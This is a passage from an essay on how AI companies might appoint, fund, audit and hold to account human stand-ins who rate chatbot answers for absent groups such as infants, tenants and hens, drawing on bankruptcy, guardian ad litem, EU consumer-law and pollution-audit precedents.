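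A court heard the charge more fully in 2019, in the bankruptcy of the Fairbanks Company, a small Georgia business that had sold valves containing asbestos. Fairbanks nominated James Patton, a lawyer who had represented future claimants in five other bankruptcies. The U.S. Trustee argued that Fairbanks shouldn't be allowed to "handpick its adversary." The same law firms appeared in case after case, so a representative who wanted more work had a reason to "go along to get along." The Trustee also pointed to shrinking payments for future claimants in other cases and a reluctance to pursue fraud, and nominated three other people.

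Judge Bonapfel took the charge seriously. He compared the job to a guardian ad litem's, gave Fairbanks's preference no special weight, and heard all four candidates testify. He asked whom future claimants would want to hire, and he appointed Patton. He thought all four could have done the job, but that Patton's experience would save money despite his high hourly rate. Patton's testimony had also persuaded him that Patton would be independent.

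Patton was also involved in the bankruptcy of Imerys, a talc producer facing more than 14,000 claimants. Imerys had hired him several months before it filed, to negotiate on behalf of future claimants, and then asked the court to appoint him. His law firm had represented two of Imerys's insurers in a separate dispute about asbestos. The bankruptcy judge, not the insurers, first raised this as a possible problem and demanded more information. The judge appointed Patton because he had taken no part in that dispute and his firm had set up a barrier between the two teams.

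A federal appeals court upheld the appointment but set a stricter standard for future ones. Krause (2022), in *In re Imerys Talc America*, wrote that a representative must be independent of the company and everyone else in the case, loyal only to future claimants, and able to argue effectively for their best interests. Many courts had required only that the representative be "disinterested." The court still allowed minor conflicts of interest that are unlikely to harm future claimants, partly because few people do this work. In a 2010 survey of 29 large trusts, seven people had each served two or more.

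Neither case shows that Patton was compliant, and two judges who looked into it thought he wasn't. But the U.S. Trustee could still have been right about the incentive. One could compare what future claimants received under representatives proposed by companies with what they received under other representatives, but there may be too few of the latter.

AI companies would probably create a similar market. There are only a few large developers, and someone who had learned to rate medical advice on behalf of infants would hope to work for more than one of them. The Fairbanks procedure would help, because children's charities could propose rivals to the company's candidate and an outside panel could question them all before choosing. The panel would have to look for conflicts of interest itself, as the judge did in Imerys, because infants can't point them out. Paying stand-ins from a fund that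 all the developers supported would also make them less dependent on any one company's goodwill.

### Qualified organizations

The European Union lets certain organizations sue businesses on behalf of consumers. National governments designate these organizations, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020) sets six conditions for any that want to sue in another member state. The organization must:

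- have at least 12 months of public work protecting consumers behind it
- have a legitimate interest in protecting them, according to its own statutes
- be a nonprofit
- be solvent
- be free from the influence of anyone other than consumers who has a financial interest in the lawsuit, and have procedures to keep it that way
- publish evidence of all this in plain language, along with its general sources of funding

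Governments can set their own conditions for domestic lawsuits. They must check at least every five years whether organizations still meet the six conditions, and remove any that don't. A business being sued can also question whether an organization meets them. In compensation cases, nobody may fund a lawsuit against a competitor. A similar rule for AI would stop one developer from paying a charity to challenge another's chatbot.

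Much of this would work for organizations that nominate stand-ins. The condition about influence would need changing, because it assumes that consumers can steer the organization. A charity for infants takes all its instructions from adults, and some of its donors may sell baby formula. Twelve months of public work also wouldn't prove that an organization understands the group it speaks for. An animal charity that opposed all farming might reject every answer about housing hens, including one that would give them more room. The company could accept nominations from several organizations and test the nominees on questions that have known answers.

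The directive also has a sensible rule about consent. An organization that only asks a court to stop an illegal practice doesn't need consumers' permission or proof that anyone lost money. If it seeks compensation, consumers must have a way to join or stay out, because the result may bind them. By analogy, a charity wouldn't need any parent's consent to ask a company to stop giving bad advice about formula, but it shouldn't be able to settle a sick baby's claim without that consent.

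Consumers who have joined one compensation case can't also have another organization represent them in a case about the same thing. A company with many stand-ins might need a similar rule, because a disabled two-year-old could otherwise be counted twice, with one trustee for toddlers and another for disabled people.

These organizations may eventually be able to enforce parts of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 110* (2024) adds the act to the laws they can sue under. But lawmakers have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's *Representative Actions Directive* reports that some member states hadn't yet written the directive into their own law. The directive also protects only consumers, so it wouldn't protect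 hens.

### Expertise or experience?

A housing lawyer and someone who has lost her home could both claim to speak for tenants. American rules on medical research with prisoners favor experience of prison life. An ethics board must approve any such study funded by the federal health department before it begins. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved* (1978) requires at least one board member to be a prisoner or a suitably qualified prisoner representative. Most of the other members must have no connection with the prison. OHRP's *Prisoner Involvement in Research* (2003), guidance from the office that oversees these boards, advises that a representative who has never been a prisoner should know prison conditions well "from the perspective of the prisoner."

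This helps with one of the board's duties, which is to decide whether the benefits of taking part, such as better food or a chance to earn money, are so attractive compared with ordinary prison life that prisoners can't weigh the risks properly. A doctor can estimate the risks of a drug, but a former prisoner has a better idea of how much risk someone in prison would accept for those benefits.

The board also needs this member when it reviews changes to a study or reports of unexpected problems. An AI company that consulted tenants only once, before training, would be doing less.

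In "Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women? A Contingent 'Yes'" (1999), Mansbridge argued that shared experience was most valuable in two situations. The first was when a group distrusted outsiders, since people may speak more openly to someone like themselves. The second was when a group's interests were so new that nobody had yet put them into words. A representative then has to respond to questions that no one foresaw, and her own experience may guide her. Mansbridge also thought shared identity could help where people had long treated a group as unfit to govern, because seeing its members in office could change that view. She warned against assuming that any one woman could speak for all women.

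Both of her main conditions apply to many tenants. They may distrust a panel that a company has set up, and most have had little time to think about landlords who use chatbots. So a company that needs a tenants' advocate should look for someone who has received an eviction notice. Preferably it should find several such people, since a tenant in a city tower and one in a rural trailer may want different things.

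The company can't appoint anyone who shares the experience of infants or hens, so it has to rely on experts, such as a pediatric nurse or an animal welfare scientist.

Some absent groups can be partly represented by people with related experience. A 20-year-old who grew up in foster care can't speak for a particular six-year-old, but she may notice things in a chatbot's advice to foster parents that a child psychologist would miss. People in the early stages of dementia could help judge advice about those who can no longer speak, although they can't know how they will feel at that stage.

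## How can stand-ins be held to account by people who cannot dismiss them?

Even a carefully chosen stand-in may do the job badly. Suppose a chatbot company hires a pediatric nurse as a trustee for infants and has her compare pairs of answers about feeding and medicine. Eventually she gets bored, reads only the first few lines of each answer, and usually picks the longer one. Voters can remove a politician who works like this, but infants can't remove the nurse because they don't know she represents them.

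Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as the right of some people to apply standards to others' conduct, judge whether they have met those standards, and punish them if they haven't. Infants can't do any of these things. Accountability in this sense operates after the fact, though the prospect of punishment may make people more careful beforehand.

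The nurse does answer to the company, which can read her ratings and decline to renew her contract. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability to the people whom power affects from accountability to those who granted it. They think people argue past each other about the World Bank because they confuse the two. Its officials point out that they answer to the states that gave the bank its powers, while campaigners complain that it doesn't answer to the poor people its policies affect. Both can be right. A company that calls its trustee fully accountable may mean only that she answers to the company.

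### A third party who can punish

Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, proposed a partial remedy in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). Weak people often can't punish powerful ones, and this is unlikely to change soon, so she looked for a second-best arrangement. In what she calls surrogate accountability, a third party sets the standards, gathers the information or imposes the punishment for the weaker party. For example, donors can stop funding an aid organization that treats refugees badly, which the refugees can't do themselves.

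Rubenstein considers this usually inferior to ordinary accountability. If the donors lose interest or misjudge what the refugees need, the refugees can't punish them either. Some factory-monitoring programs answer to consumers and activists on the workers' behalf, and workers haven't always welcomed what those programs did.

An association of pediatricians could write the nurse's standards, such as reading every answer in full and checking doses against a published source. An independent auditor could have someone else rate a sample of the answers she rated, and a panel outside the company could have the power to dismiss her. If the company did all three jobs, infants would gain little. The charity that nominated her would also be a poor choice to run the audit, since a bad result would embarrass it.

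The panel would then need an overseer, and that overseer would need one too. No arrangement removes this problem, but infants would be safer with several outside bodies that have different interests than with a single body that nobody watches.

### Who pays the trustee?

Good evidence from India shows what happens when inspectors depend on the businesses they inspect. In Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. The rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

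Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audit system was largely corrupt. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors were probably not taking them. Independent engineers measured pollution at the same places and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

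In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, Duflo and colleagues changed the audit system for a randomly chosen half. These factories had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, and in the second year auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

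The four changes were made together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. An AI regulator could copy all of them. Developers would pay into a fund, an outside body would assign trustees to companies at random for a fixed salary, and other experts would re-rate a fifth of the trustees' work without warning. The fund would have to pay for investigations as well as salaries, which is what the funding dispute in Wales is about. But pollution is easier to measure than an infant's interests, so re-rating would work better for questions about medicine doses than for questions about bedtimes.

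### Reasons, removal and rivals

Publishing reasons would expose some mistakes. If the nurse wrote that she had preferred an answer because babies need extra water in hot weather, any pediatrician who read it would object. The company couldn't publish reasons for all of her 10,000 ratings, so the auditor should pick a random sample and ask her to explain them. Reasons are better at exposing ignorance than bias, because a trustee can choose by instinct and invent a respectable reason afterward.

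Conflict-of-interest rules deal with one source of bias, money. They could bar the nurse from owning shares in the company or taking fees from a baby formula maker, but they wouldn't reveal that she likes the engineers she works with or has always believed in firm bedtimes.

A single seven-year term, like the one the Venice Commission suggests for ombudsmen, would free the nurse from worrying about renewal, but it would also remove a reason to keep working hard. Auditors who had to leave a factory under Gujarat's three-year limit still needed business from others, and a reputation for strictness would not have helped them get it. A trustee who expects to work for a second AI company after her term has the same reason to be agreeable.

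The power to remove a trustee for a stated cause, such as neglect or taking bribes, should offset some of the security of a long term. But it only works if someone discovers the misconduct. Gujarat's regulator could take away an auditor's certificate, yet it barely looked at the auditors' reports because it thought they were so unreliable. The rules should also specify whether honest incompetence is a cause for removal. If it isn't, a hard-working trustee who is usually wrong could stay for the full seven years.

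Outside reviewers can find patterns that nobody would see in a single rating, such as the bored nurse's preference for long answers. But they need the records, and Australia's Ombudsman did not get them promptly during Robodebt. Reviewers may also have the same training as the trustee, and so the same blind spots.

A rival advocate has more reason to search for mistakes than a reviewer does. The company could pay someone to argue for tired parents, or hire a second infant advocate who disagrees with the nurse about sleep. Either would look for evidence that the nurse had left out. But both would probably ignore anyone the dispute wasn't about, just as two experts arguing about how many eggs a toddler should eat are unlikely to mention the welfare of the hens.

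### Should people be able to sue a stand-in?

American courts have had to decide whether a child can sue her guardian ad litem. One such case is *Nichols v. Fahrenkamp*, from the Illinois Appellate Court in 2018. Alexis Nichols was 11 when she received a $600,000 settlement for injuries from a car accident. A court put her mother in charge of the money and appointed a lawyer, David Fahrenkamp, as Nichols's guardian ad litem. Nichols later sued her mother for allegedly withdrawing about $79,500 and spending it on herself. The judge awarded Nichols only $16,365, plus legal fees and a car, and said he would not hold the mother responsible for spending that the guardian had approved.

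Nichols then sued Fahrenkamp. She said he had never spoken to her, and that she didn't know she had a guardian until after she turned 18. He said he had met her three times and given her his business card when she was 11. The appellate court doubted that an 11-year-old would know what to do with the card. It reasoned that a guardian with no independent duty to the child would be "an empty gesture," and let the lawsuit go ahead.

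The Illinois Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Alexis Nichols v. David Fahrenkamp* (2019). It gave Fahrenkamp immunity for anything he did within the scope of his appointment, so it didn't matter whose account was true. According to the Illinois State Bar Association, the ruling protects guardians who make recommendations to a court about a child's best interests.

Most American courts that have considered the question also give guardians immunity, though some attach conditions. The New Mexico Supreme Court (1991) held that immunity depends on whether the guardian is acting mainly as an arm of the court. It later gave full immunity to one type of guardian in custody disputes. Even when a guardian has no immunity, there may be nobody who can sue on the child's behalf. In a New York case published by FindLaw, an appeals court held that a mother had no right to sue her child's court-appointed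 lawyer, either for herself or for the child.

The main argument for immunity is that guardians need to be independent. In a custody fight, one parent will usually dislike the guardian's recommendation, and a guardian who feared lawsuits might favor the parent who seemed more likely to sue. Without immunity, fewer lawyers might take the job. But immunity also protects careless guardians.

In Nichols's case, the guardian's approval reduced what her mother owed, and his immunity meant that he owed nothing. An AI company could benefit in the same way. If a chatbot's advice injured a baby, the company might tell a court that a trustee for infants had approved such answers, while the trustee's contract protected her from being sued. A law could prevent this by making the company equally liable whether or not a stand-in had approved the answer. The trustee could then reasonably have immunity for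 honest mistakes, since the company is the party most able to intimidate her with a lawsuit. She should still be liable for taking bribes, and immunity shouldn't protect her from dismissal.

### An audit for people who can answer

Tenants can check their trustee's work even if they can't dismiss her. Suppose the rules require that, in at least 80% of pairs, she choose the letter most tenants prefer. An auditor draws a random sample of the pairs she has already rated, asks tenants which letter in each pair they would rather receive, and counts how often she chose the one most of them prefer.

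The auditor wants to catch a trustee who is right only 68% of the time, which is about how well relatives predict patients' choices, but doesn't want to fail one who meets the standard. Let p₀ be the required rate, 0.80, and p₁ the poor rate, 0.68. The number of pairs the auditor needs is about:

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of failing a trustee who is right exactly 80% of the time to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching one who is right 68% of the time. Putting in the numbers gives:

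n = [(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.466) / 0.12]² ≈ 77

The trustee fails if she matches the tenants on 55 or fewer of the 77 pairs. Smaller shortfalls are much harder to detect, and the auditor would need about 420 pairs to catch a trustee who matches the tenants 75% of the time.

The 77 comparisons have to be independent. If they came in 11 batches of seven similar letters, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same batch, they would give only as much information as about 28 independent ones. The trustee also mustn't know in advance which pairs the auditor will check.

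The calculation assumes that the auditor knows which letter most tenants prefer. But if tenants split 65–35, a random panel of 20 will pick the less popular letter about 9% of the time. A trustee who is right 80% of the time would match the panel on only about 75% of pairs, and one who is right 68% of the time would match it on about 65%. The auditor would have to lower the pass mark and use about 130 pairs, which means collecting 2,600 answers from tenants. That is worth doing if the trustee rates tens of thousands of pairs, but for a few hundred the company should ask the tenants directly.

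The trustee should have a chance to explain the mismatches. If she rejected a popular letter because it gave the wrong notice period, the auditor could tell a new panel the correct period and ask again.

A trustee shouldn't lose her job over a single failed audit. If the auditor repeated the test every year of a seven-year term, a trustee who was right exactly 80% of the time would have about a 30% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.95⁷). It would be better to audit her again on new pairs after any failure and dismiss her only if she failed both audits. In any one year, a trustee who was right 80% of the time would then have a 0.25% chance of being dismissed, while one who was right 68% of the time would have a 64% chance.

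### When nobody can answer yet

An auditor can't run this test on a trustee for hens, because it needs a second opinion from the party the trustee represents. The auditor could show the trustee the same pair twice to see whether she was consistent, or have another animal scientist rate it. These checks would catch carelessness, but not a mistake that both scientists shared. For people not yet born, an auditor can check only whether the trustee did her work properly, such as whether she read the answers and considered the relevant research.

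Children are different because most of them will eventually be able to respond to what their stand-ins said for them. Nichols was able to challenge her guardian's work as an adult partly because a court had kept a record of it. An AI company could keep its trustees' disputed ratings and the reasons for them, then ask a random sample of 18-year-olds to review the ratings made during their childhood.

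Letting the people represented judge their trustee later would work best for teenagers. A trustee for 14-year-olds might favor answers that told parents everything a teenager said about drugs or sex. Four years later, those teenagers could say whether this had made them safer or just stopped them from asking for help. The company could hold back part of the trustee's pay until then, or publish their verdict on the organization that nominated her.

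For two-year-olds, the review would come 16 years later, and hardly any of them would remember their bedtimes. They might also approve of a strict routine because strict parents had raised them. Any child who died after bad medical advice would be missing from the sample. A review this late can't help the people who take part in it, so its main use would be to improve standards for trustees who represent younger children.

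### Is the stand-in only for show?

A stand-in may also protect the company more than she protects the absent party. Coyne warns of what might be called "responsibility laundering," in which a company presents its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public but keeps control over their judgments. When an answer hurts someone, the raters seem partly to blame, although the company made most of the decisions.

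The way a company checks its raters can show whose preferences they are expected to represent. Coyne notes that in OpenAI's 2022 project, the researchers tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That was a reasonable test for raters who were meant to apply the researchers' own preferences. But if a company used it on a trustee for tenants, a trustee who agreed with the tenants 90% of the time and with the company only 60% would lose her job, even though she represented the tenants well.

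Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call a similar abuse "participation-washing". In one of their examples, some cities require developers to hold workshops with residents before they can get a permit, and the workshops can turn into a performance in which the experts ignore what residents tell them. Sloane and colleagues contrast such short consultations with long partnerships that benefit both sides. They also describe a third form, participation as work, in which people improve a system through their labor, often without being paid or even knowing they are doing it.

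*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects these categories with Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation," an older scale that ranks arrangements by how much power citizens actually get. A trustee for tenants could have a great deal of influence while the tenants had none, so her appointment might not get them onto the ladder at all. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking who mainly benefits. The company gets good publicity as soon as it announces the nurse's appointment, but infants benefit only if the chatbot's answers improve.

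A company could reply that appointing the stand-in doesn't necessarily make it dishonest. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies and then let them make decisions, including decisions about the government. A company could do the same by giving an outside panel control over a trustee's appointment and pay. Keeping the final say isn't deceptive either, as long as the company admits it. Coyne thinks leaving responsibility with developers may even be an advantage, because somebody then has to answer for the harm. Sloane and colleagues, however, doubt that commercial AI products can be truly just. Even if they are right, a baby is better off with a trustee who changes bad advice than with one who doesn't.

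An outsider would need certain facts to tell an independent stand-in from a token one:

| What the company publishes | What an outsider could learn | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the stand-in | Whom she has reason to please | She may hope for later work elsewhere |
| How often she disagreed with the company's own choice | Whether the company picked someone agreeable | The disagreements may be trivial |
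| How often the company overruled her, and why | Who really decides | She may have stopped raising objections |
| Every audit result, including failures | Whether she judges well | The auditor may have used easy cases |
| How many of the chatbot's answers changed because of her | Whether she has any influence | The changes may affect only the wording |

The number of ratings a stand-in supplied is a poor measure of her influence, because a majority vote on each pair of answers can override all of them. To measure her influence, the company could train one version of the chatbot with her ratings and two without them, then compare their answers to 1,000 new questions. Answers will differ a little between the two versions without her ratings, because training runs vary. If adding her ratings changes no more answers than that, she has had no measurable effect. She should be free to publish her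 own account of the results without the company's permission.
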